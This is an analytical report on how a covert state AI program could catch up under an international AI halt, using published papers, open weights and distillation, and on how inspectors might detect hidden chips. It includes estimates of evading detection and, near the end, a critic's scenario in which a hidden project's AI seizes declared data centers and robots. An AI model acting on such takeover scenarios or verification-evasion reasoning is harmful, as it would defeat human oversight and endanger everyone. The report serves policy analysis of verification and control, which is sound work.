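Inspectors can detect a program's size more easily than its aims. A program that only uses downloaded models needs some storage and a few chips, and the draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored. Inspectors would probably find such a program only through an informant, a lucky search or the consequences of what it did.

Small experiments are nearly as hard to find. Scher cites earlier work by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect all clusters of that size. But researchers tend to keep records, which a search might uncover, and they often have to test promising ideas on more chips.

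Training at scale is more visible. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because data centers have distinctive cooling equipment. Satellites might miss smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expect finding sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. A reserve of chips stored in a warehouse needs no cooling, so inspectors would have to trace the chips through sales records or find someone willing to talk.

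A state that secretly retrained DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 chips might therefore be easier to catch than a group testing new ideas on eight chips, although only the second group would be trying to get ahead of published research. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, partly because many small sites can train a model together. Tracking would make it harder to assemble a large cluster or a reserve of chips, but it would do little to stop a program that needs only a few chips and a file it has already downloaded.

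## What papers and released models hand over

A program that downloads an open-weight model can use it from the first day as well as anyone else with the same hardware. But a program that wants to build its own models may not even match published research.

A program can borrow from others' work by reading papers, downloading model weights, or training its own model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Each method leaves gaps that the program has to fill with its own staff, data or chips.

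### Learning from papers

Anyone can read a published method, but using it takes absorptive capacity, the skill at following other people's research mentioned earlier. In papers from 1989 and 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that firms build this skill largely through research of their own. A simplified version of their 1989 model is:

Z = M + γ(M) × P

Here M is the firm's own research, P is the outside research it could learn from, and Z is the total knowledge it gains. γ is the fraction of P the firm can absorb, and it rises with M. As an invented example, suppose P is 100 units. A team that does 1 unit of research and absorbs 20 percent of P gains 21 units. A team that does 5 units and absorbs 60 percent gains 65. The second team's four extra units of research let it absorb 40 more units of outside research.

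In the imitation models described earlier, this would make the copying rate φ rise with the own-research rate u, so a secret program that did no research would copy slowly.

Some of what a good team knows never gets into its papers, even if it wants to share everything. Sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge. Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. He reported in 1974 that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded using written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

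AI research is probably easier to copy than a laser, since programmers can share the exact code behind a result. But a reader can't learn from the code how to recognise that a month-long training run is going wrong, or which published ideas to ignore. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A newcomer has to repeat the tests that showed other companies which changes to skip.

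Papers also convey some kinds of progress better than others. The AI Futures Project's Plan A separates progress that spreads easily, such as new architectures and better optimisers (the rules for adjusting a network during training), from progress that doesn't, such as huge libraries of reinforcement-learning environments, software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that depend on large amounts of compute. A few pages of mathematics and code can describe an optimiser completely. A description of ten thousand practice tasks is much less useful than the tasks themselves, and a program may gain little from code written for chips it doesn't have. The group wants regulators to steer companies towards progress that is hard to pass on.

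How much a secret program would miss by relying on published papers depends on which kind of progress has mattered most. An Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If the compute needed for a given result fell tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. The essay suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some came from methods that work best at large scale. It treats this explanation as uncertain, because studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress. But developers do spend heavily on data. The data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. If better data is the main cause, a secret program could read every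 paper and still lack the main source of the gains.

The leading companies also seem to explain less of their work than they did around 2020, although the recent evidence is indirect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) needed data on families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes. They found enough for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Epoch AI says that outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a model. It also found too little public information to estimate a trend for post-training, the later stages of training that make a raw model useful. So outsiders lack basic facts about important recent models, but this doesn't establish that companies publish less each year.

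Weights are easier to get. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a widely used index at the start of September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open. A major American laboratory had also just resumed releasing weights.

### Downloading weights

A program that downloads a released model benefits from the model developer's unpublished data and methods. It gets the skills the model learned from practice tasks, even if the program could never have assembled those tasks itself.

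However, a secret program doesn't get the recipe for making the models. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and none included the data recipe that the definition asks for. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone don't give people the access they need to study and modify a system. Developers could release more. According to Mozilla's introduction, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code. A secret program would learn much more about making models from such a release, even if the model itself were weaker.

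Without the training recipe, a program can adapt a model but can't train it again with a change, such as removing data it distrusts or making the network twice as large. The program's additions may also become outdated quickly. If it spends two months training a downloaded model to do military planning and a better model then comes out, it can reuse its data but has to repeat the training.

The program must also pay to run the model, and the best open models are large. In Mozilla's comparison, the best one that fits on a single server scores about ten points below the top of the index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below. A hidden group with one server can therefore download every open model but is still slightly behind the open frontier.

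Free weights take skill to use as well. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to work with. The most common answer was high infrastructure or compute costs, at 27 percent, followed by security and compliance concerns at 26 percent. Deployment was too complex for 23 percent, and 18 percent had difficulty adapting models to their needs. Only 12 percent reported no major challenges. A well-funded state laboratory would presumably cope better than the average developer. It would still need engineers, but many more people can run and adapt a released model than can reproduce a frontier training run from papers.

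### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer uses an existing model, the teacher, to produce material for training another, the student. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 percent of the compute used to train the original.

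Distillation partly makes up for the missing data recipe. A secret program that can't see a model's training data can use the model to generate millions of worked answers, then train its own model on them. But the program still has to choose good questions, discard bad answers, run the original model and train its own.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when it is worthwhile to use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on as many as 512 billion tokens, and compared their errors in predicting text. With enough compute or data, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. With less, distillation was more efficient, but only if the teacher already existed or would be used for more than training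 one student.

A free-rider always has a teacher because somebody else has paid to train one, but the free-rider still has to pay to run it. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it. Running a teacher ten times the student's size therefore takes more than three times as much compute per token as training the student. A program can save the teacher's outputs and reuse them for several students.

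Distillation might also exceed the ceiling in the parity argument. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student model larger than its teacher could outperform it. This happened with the weaker teachers, those of up to 2.72 billion parameters, and only with limited distillation data. Given enough data, the student copied its teacher so closely that its error rose back to the teacher's level. The study doesn't explain why the student overtakes the teacher.

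So in principle a program could beat the best released model by distilling it into a larger one, without inventing anything, but a hidden program is unlikely to manage this. The best open models are far larger than those in the experiments, and training a student bigger than its teacher would take so much compute that ordinary training might do as well. A program with few chips would train students smaller than the teacher, and these usually end up worse than it. Busbridge and colleagues also found that too strong a teacher can produce a worse student, apparently because the student can't imitate it well, so the best model available for download may not be the best teacher.

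Developers can also distil closed models, by sending them questions as customers do and training on the answers. This lets them borrow from models that may be ahead of any released openly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale and against the company's rules. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said that the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

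This is one company's account of its competitors, and it doesn't measure how much the copied material improved anyone's system. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and uses the episode to argue for them, saying that the laboratories' rapid progress depended in significant part on American models. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the largest training set that Busbridge and colleagues used. That could be very valuable for refining a model that already works, but it is far too little to train a large one from scratch. Anthropic itself says that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips.

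Copying a closed model is also riskier for a secret program than downloading an open one, because the company that runs the model can see the questions. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular laboratory and caught MiniMax's before MiniMax released the resulting model. Closed models also usually provide less information, since customers mostly see text, while anyone with the weights can see the teacher's full probabilities. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, students that learned only the teacher's top choice for each token became overconfident. A secret program might do better to wait for others to distil closed models and release the results. If Anthropic is right about the three laboratories, some of what they took may already be in open models.

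### How fast catching up gets cheaper

Better methods, better data and distillation all reduce the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in that compute. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to learn from or knows in advance that the goal is achievable.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the historical estimate of about threefold a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used a formula that relates a language model's error to its number of parameters and the amount of text it trains on. They let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and fitted the rate of increase to the record from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and Epoch AI lists its uncertainty as 1.5 to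 64 times a year.

Ho and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold in 2025. They first combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score, C, for each of 179 models. They then assumed:

C = k log F + b

Here F is the training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The average Δb was 0.297 and the average k was 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6. But k came from just twelve LLaMA models, in the three families with enough data. The LLaMA 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4, while the LLaMA 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. A lower k gives a higher factor because better methods must then explain more of the improvement. When statistical error is also included, the range is 1 to 50.

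The highest of these estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each score on an index of ten tests fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average in which he gave some scores more weight, using his own judgement, was close to 60-fold.

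The studies' estimates differ partly because they include different models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute used to train the teacher is hidden. Scher kept them in, which is the right choice for a free-rider, because someone else has already trained the teacher. His period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which improve their answers by working through problems at length. These models get more out of their training but use more compute each time they run, so part of the saving is only a shift of compute from training to use. Newer models may also do well on tests partly because developers train for those tests.

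Scher's data are also noisy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a rate of about 2 for one score and nearly 30,000 for another. The very high rate is partly due to Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute, and a model released about a week later that took far less. After a critic objected, Scher left out two such compute-heavy models. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Overall, he expected a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. The critic, who had called the method unreliable, still forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

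Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three that work out at roughly three- to fourfold a year. They agree less than they seem to, because one concerns training compute, another is the personal guess of Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on the prices users pay. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50.

The table applies some of these rates to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong open model from September 2025 that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It shows the cost of matching the model a year later with H100 chips running at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed. The prices are scaled from the earlier figure of $500,000 for sixteen chips and leave out buildings, electricity and staff.

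| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips to finish in 30 days | Price of those chips | Time on 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 | $46 million | 7.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 490 | $15 million | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ | 250 | $8 million | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²³ | 93 | $3 million | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 6.3 × 10²² | 25 | $0.8 million | 6 to 7 weeks |

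The draft halt described earlier would leave at most sixteen H100s unmonitored. At the sixfold rate, a program on that many chips would need over a year to match the model, and by then the open frontier would probably have moved on. At the 60-fold rate, it would need less than two months, and inspectors would have little chance of finding it by looking for chips.

A secret program probably wouldn't get all of these savings. MIRI's method is based on whichever developer reached a given score with the least compute, and that developer may have used data it never released. A program with only the paper and the weights would need more compute, though distilling that developer's model might recover some of the difference.

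The rates also come from years when developers kept publishing methods and releasing better models to learn from. Under a halt, the savings would slow once a program had distilled the models it already had and tried the published ideas it hadn't yet used.

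## What it costs to go beyond published work

Once a secret program has absorbed the published methods, whether it can get ahead of them depends largely on its own-research rate, u. Nobody has measured u for a hidden project, but it can be estimated from what past discoveries cost and how many chips such a project could get.

### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025) describes *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* as the first empirical study of how much compute it takes to develop new methods. He began with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models when they came out and whose developers had described the training in detail. Both build on earlier versions, so he also reviewed LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used.

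For each innovation, Barnett read the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model its authors trained, including test runs that removed one component at a time to see what it contributed. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used. The table gives some of his examples. Its last two columns convert his figures into H100-equivalents and into the time one H100 would take at half its rated speed.

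| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100e) | Time on one H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 5 hours |
| AdamW | adjusts the network during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | not given | 10 hours |
| Transformer | basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 22 hours |
| RMSNorm | keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 3 days |
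| FlashAttention | speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 15 days |
| ZeRO | spreads training over many chips | negligible | 51 | not applicable |

On these figures, one modern chip could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in less than a day. Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. A limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would also have ruled out only about half. Scher rounds that compute to 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s at half speed would perform in about three days.

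ZeRO is one of nine innovations that took almost no computation to develop. Many of these get exactly the same mathematical result faster, so researchers could check them without training whole models. But the researchers needed many chips for a short time to test whether the methods worked across a large machine. A hidden group with eight chips would find this work difficult, even though it uses few operations.

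The experiments are getting more expensive. If we exclude the nine that used almost no computation, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 16-bit precision and half speed would need four years to do that much computation.

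Barnett's totals leave out much of the compute behind these discoveries. Papers seldom report the compute used on ideas that failed, or on the later, larger tests that other teams ran to confirm the result. He also couldn't count discoveries that companies kept secret, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, most of these researchers had no strong reason to save compute. Under a strict limit, they could have stopped unpromising experiments earlier and run the rest at a smaller size. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute the developers used, but the amount they needed could be below those figures.

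The missing failures may matter less than they seem for the ideas that take the least compute to test. If a team tried twenty ideas at 10²¹ FLOP each for every one that worked, eight H100s could run all the trials in two months.

A small group might still have few successes, even though each one costs little. The 36 innovations came from a field with thousands of researchers, and nobody knew beforehand which ideas would end up in Llama 3. The examples in the table date from 2016 onwards, and if the whole list covers about nine years, the world produced around four such innovations a year. A secret program with u = 0.05 would find one every five years, and a program with u = 0.5 would find two a year. These rates are crude because the list covers only two families of models and counts a minor speed-up the same as the transformer.

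### Ideas that only work at scale

A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, as saying in 2025 that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly, and that finding the promising ones takes larger experiments. Alex Paino made a similar point in the remarks about GPT-4.5 mentioned earlier. Scher also cites 2025 work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most consequential innovations were compute-dependent, meaning their benefit changes with the scale of training.

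Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort methods into those that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute. They measured the benefit of a method by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same performance

A gain of 3 means the new method gets the same result with a third of the compute. The researchers estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer, about 7 for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, and classed all three as compute-dependent. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. The researchers listed FlashAttention and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text among the methods that help at every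 scale.

They then trained small language models of two sizes with different combinations of methods. The methods they expected to help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach a scale at which the compute-dependent methods were worth using.

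The transformer is a less clear example of a compute-dependent method. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain from translation models in the original paper, which took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. So a twentyfold gain was already visible in training runs that one H100 could now finish in less than half a day. But they also cite research showing that an older design was more efficient than the transformer at small scales. Whether a method looks compute-dependent seems to depend on the task and on what researchers compare it with.

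For a secret program, it matters more that researchers can discover a compute-dependent method without using much compute. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may often first identify such methods in small experiments and only later see the full benefit. Barnett's findings can therefore be consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because Barnett measured the compute used in the paper that introduced an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues looked at how much the idea was worth at different scales.

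### Finding an idea and confirming it

As an invented example, suppose a small program tries fifty ideas in small trials that use 10²¹ FLOP each. Five look promising, so the team tests them again at 10²⁴ FLOP each, and one still works. The small trials use 5 × 10²² FLOP in total and the large tests use 5 × 10²⁴, or 99 percent of the compute.

A group with eight H100s could run the fifty small trials in about five months but would need forty years for the five large tests. A group with 1,000 chips could do everything in about four months. If the program wanted to train models near today's frontier, the large tests would have to be a hundred times bigger. They would then take 32 years with 1,000 chips, or a little over three weeks with 500,000.

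A program can avoid some of this cost when it borrows published ideas. If DeepSeek releases a good model and describes its design, other developers know that the design works at that size. No one else has tested a program's own discovery at large scale, so the program has to pay for those tests or use the discovery in an expensive training run without knowing whether it will help.

Using published work untested is less reckless for a program that only trains small models, because the program needs methods that work at that scale. It could adopt only ideas that help at every scale, but it would then miss compute-dependent methods, which Sanderson and colleagues say often bring the largest advances.

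DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a team with fewer chips can do. Training it took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as a roughly 11-fold gain in efficiency, but warn that the models also differed in hardware and in other ways, and that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. A thousand chips would need almost four months to complete DeepSeek-V3's training. The 2.8 million hours leave out the experiments behind the model. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

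### How many chips a hidden project might have

A project with 500,000 chips is in a very different position from one with eight, so any estimate of u depends on how much hardware a state could hide. The most detailed public estimate is in the supplement on covert projects to *AI 2040*, the scenario introduced earlier.

The supplement estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 0.5 percent. These figures assume that the effort begins a year before the agreement starts and that the American government carries out the scenario's policies competently. One author thinks an American project could probably hide a similar share, though the team analysed that case less closely.

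Participants in the online discussion of the scenario also mention a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But in the branch where a covert project goes ahead, the project has only about 500,000, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at that time.

The 1.5 million is an estimate of how many chips a project could divert, before allowing for the chance of detection, while the 500,000 is an assumption for one version of the story. The two figures also seem to refer to different world totals. If 1.5 million chips are 0.5 percent of the total, the total is 300 million, but the 200 million figure is for the start of 2029, and the stock is growing quickly. With a total of 200 million, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, so 500,000 is well inside it.

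Hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult. At about 10 megawatts per 10,000, the figure used earlier, they would draw 500 megawatts. Newer chips do more with the same power, but the project would probably still need dozens of sites small enough for satellites to miss, or some way of disguising larger ones. The scenario's team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size but isn't sure.

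The team also disagrees about the estimate. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, says many of his colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably.

### From chips to a research rate

Companies use about half of the scenario's 200 million chips for AI research and development. If a hidden project uses all of its 500,000 chips for research, it has 0.5 percent as much research compute as everyone else. If progress is proportional to compute, which is the simplest assumption, u is about 0.005. If progress rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model of racing companies, u is about 0.07.

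The table applies the same calculation to other amounts. For 1.5 million chips, it uses a world total of 300 million.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Research chips elsewhere | Share | u if proportional | u if square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 100 million | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 million | 150 million | 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2.8 million | 100 million | 2.8% | 0.028 | 0.17 |

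In the earlier model, where a program's position is u × R − L, a program that takes four months to absorb published work and keeps its discoveries private for a year needs a u of about a third to match published research. None of these projects comes close. Even with 2.8 million chips and the more generous assumption, the project's methods would be two months behind. The project with 500,000 chips would be between three and four months behind, because its own research would make up less than a month of the four-month delay.

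The choice between the two assumptions changes u by a factor of 14 for the project with 500,000 chips, which is more than most of the uncertainty about how many chips a state could hide. For u to reach a third for this project, progress would have to rise with roughly the fifth root of compute, so that 200 times as many chips would only triple the rate of discovery. That seems unlikely if confirming ideas at scale takes as much compute as Dean and Shazeer suggest. It might be closer to the truth if most useful ideas are like the half of Barnett's list that needed less compute, and a good team can recognise them from small experiments.

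The square root could be reasonable because large research communities waste effort. Ten companies may run the same failed experiment without telling one another. If every group duplicates other groups' work, a project with 0.5 percent of the researchers and chips will make more than 0.5 percent of the discoveries. A secret project that reads everybody's papers can also avoid some duplication, because it knows what others have reported trying. The transparency Plan A requires would help the companies avoid duplication too, which would lower the hidden project's u.

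### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

The calculation so far doesn't include researchers. A state that can't get more chips might hire more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully, write faster code and get more from each result. How far this works depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is near zero, they add almost nothing until more chips arrive.

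Scher says that no one has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, and that earlier analyses of automated AI research disagree about how tight the limit is. He cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) and Davidson (2025). Most of this debate is about whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. The same relationship between research labor and compute applies to a hidden project with many people and little hardware.

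A standard formula shows what is at stake. Let k be the project's research compute and n its number of researchers, both as fractions of what the open world has. If the two inputs are equally important, the project's rate is:

u = (½k^ρ + ½n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of k × n. When σ is 0, u is the smaller of k and n.

The table compares two staff sizes for a project with 0.5 percent of the research compute. One column gives the project 5 percent of the world's relevant researchers. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of them, so this might mean about 1,000 people. The other column gives the project as many researchers as the whole open world. That is impossible with human staff, but it shows how much almost unlimited labour could achieve.

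| Elasticity of substitution | u with 5% of the researchers | u with 100% of the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.29 |

With 1,000 researchers, the project is slow at every elasticity in the table. Higher elasticities help somewhat, but even 5 percent of the world's researchers is a small share. Hiring that many people in secret would also be risky.

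The values in the column with unlimited researchers vary far more, from 0.005 to 0.29. AI systems that could do the work of researchers might bring a hidden project closer to having unlimited researchers, although the AI systems and the experiments would have to share the project's chips. The dispute over elasticity could therefore matter much more for a project staffed by AI than for one staffed by people.

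The table also shows that the square-root estimate of 0.07 is high for a small team. In this formula, with an elasticity of 1, a project reaches 0.07 only if it has as many researchers as everybody else combined, and a project with 1,000 people reaches 0.016. The square root can also come from duplicated effort, as above, in which case having fewer researchers lowers the figure less. A reasonable guess for a project with 500,000 chips and human researchers is 0.005 to 0.07, though the upper end requires fairly favourable conditions.

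Barnett gives a reason to expect some substitution. Researchers at leading laboratories have had plenty of compute, and a shortage would push them towards methods that need less compute to develop and that suit smaller models. He also doubts that American export controls on AI chips will slow the discovery of methods in rival states, because so many of the innovations he listed needed little compute and those states probably have enough hardware already. But a rival state's whole industry has many more chips and people than a project that has to stay hidden.

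### Why Plan A prefers chips to new methods

The AI Futures Project wants most of the progress under its agreement to come from training with more compute, and wants governments to hold back new methods. Inspectors can count chips and guards can protect them, but any hidden project could read about a new method, since the plan makes nearly all AI research public.

One of the scenario's authors roughly estimates that a hidden project would benefit from 38 percent of all progress under the most open version of the plan. He assumes that algorithms and data account for half of all progress and training compute for the other half. He applies the 67 percent leak rate mentioned earlier to algorithms and data, and expects 10 percent of the model weights, which embody the compute, to leak as well. If algorithms and data accounted for only a fifth of progress, the project would benefit from about 21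 percent at the same leak rates.

Growth in declared compute also shrinks the hidden project's share. If companies had ten times as many research chips and the project still had 500,000, its u would fall from 0.005 to 0.0005, or from 0.07 to 0.02. The open frontier would be moving faster while the project worked at the same speed. The hidden chips would also wear out, and a project that couldn't replace them in secret might have few left by the middle of the agreement.

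This strategy makes inspection harder in one respect. To rule out 500,000 hidden chips, inspectors have to account for 99.75 percent of all chips if there are 200 million, and 99.975 percent if there are 2 billion. The scenario acknowledges that verification gets harder as companies build more compute.

Slowing down new methods also helps the hidden project, as a halt would, because it can work at full speed while everyone else goes slowly. The project with a u of 0.07, measured against the old pace, makes about 0.85 months of old-pace progress in methods in a year. If the agreement slows open progress in methods to a fifth of the old pace, the project's four-month absorption lag puts it only 0.8 months behind. Its own progress would then bring it about level with the published methods, and slightly ahead if its findings took longer than a year to become public. With a u of 0.005, it would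 draw level only if open progress fell to about 1.5% of the old pace.

Even with equally good methods, the project would be less capable because it would still have only a two-hundredth of the compute. If methods improve threefold a year, making up that difference would take nearly five years of progress at the old pace. A project producing 0.85 months of progress a year would need almost seventy years. This is the main reason a policy of growing through compute can protect the inspected companies' lead even when they publish everything. The calculation assumes that u stays constant, which it wouldn't if the project's AI systems began to speed up its research.

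The lead could still run out before the companies have learned to make superintelligence safe. A reader of the scenario asked whether a long pause would use up the whole lead over a hidden project. The authors replied that by 2040 in the story, lie detectors and better ways of checking what chips are doing have made governments very confident that no such project exists. The plan therefore relies on the lead to give inspection time to improve. If those technologies didn't work well enough, governments might reach the end of the pause without knowing whether a hidden project was catching up.

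Some critics would rather limit compute. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen takes the objection seriously and suggests working out a version of the plan that limits capabilities mainly by limiting compute, which might also be easier to enforce.

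In the scenario, the United States and China prepare for a collapse of the agreement by making their chips easy to destroy. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each country's chips are close to the other's territory. Neither country could defend its chips for long, but each could destroy them before the other seized them. One author puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years at about 50 percent. Another puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the participants, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20 percent.

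Another critic, who favours dismantling the world's capacity to make AI chips, says abundant compute would make a hidden project more dangerous if it succeeded. The project could use its smarter AI to take over part of the declared data centers and the robots that companies had built by then. In a world with few chips and robots, the same AI would have to build its industrial base from almost nothing, and other countries would probably notice and attack. He also doubts that either great power would start such a project if both were frightened enough of AI to sign the agreement. Another participant replied that each country would still gain power from a stronger AI than the agreement allowed, so fear alone wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat.

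### A method that needs few chips

The estimates of u assume that future discoveries, like past ones, will mostly be modest improvements to large neural networks, which need large machines to be useful. A completely new approach might not need them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that researchers who work with small experimental models and publish their findings set the pace towards human-level AI. He expects that once somebody finds the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

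If he is right, counting chips would offer little protection. One commenter on the scenario compared the hidden project's hardware with the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100. A project with 1.5 million H100s would have the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains, and the only obstacle would be that nobody knows how to use it as efficiently. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, but it suggests that a few hundred thousand chips could be enough for a much better method.

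A single large discovery could also put a hidden project well ahead in methods. By the estimate given earlier, the transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress. Suppose the open world makes one discovery of that size every ten years, and a hidden project's chance of making one is proportional to its u. With a u of 0.07, its chance over a decade is about 7 percent, and with a u of 0.005 it is half a percent. A government might think either figure too high if the result could be a secret superintelligence.

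Researchers outside the hidden project are more likely to make the discovery, and under Plan A it would then be public, so the hidden project could read about it at the same time as everyone else. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says that a new approach, once known, can't be taken back from hidden projects. It proposes to slow the search by steering companies towards compute and by removing the profit from secret discoveries, since competitors could copy them straight away. It also wants governments to be able to see a dangerous line of research early enough to agree on a ban. But a ban on using a method would not remove the papers that led up to it, and one commenter asked what would stop a hidden project from recreating a forbidden algorithm.

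Another critic wants to go further and restrict what researchers can tell one another, as the United States has done with some military radar technology. He thinks unrestricted communication will probably lead to a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A defender of the plan replied that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's secret research, both governments would learn of such a method and either could run it without the other knowing. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, but thought any delay was worth having. The plan's defenders also worry that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems are.

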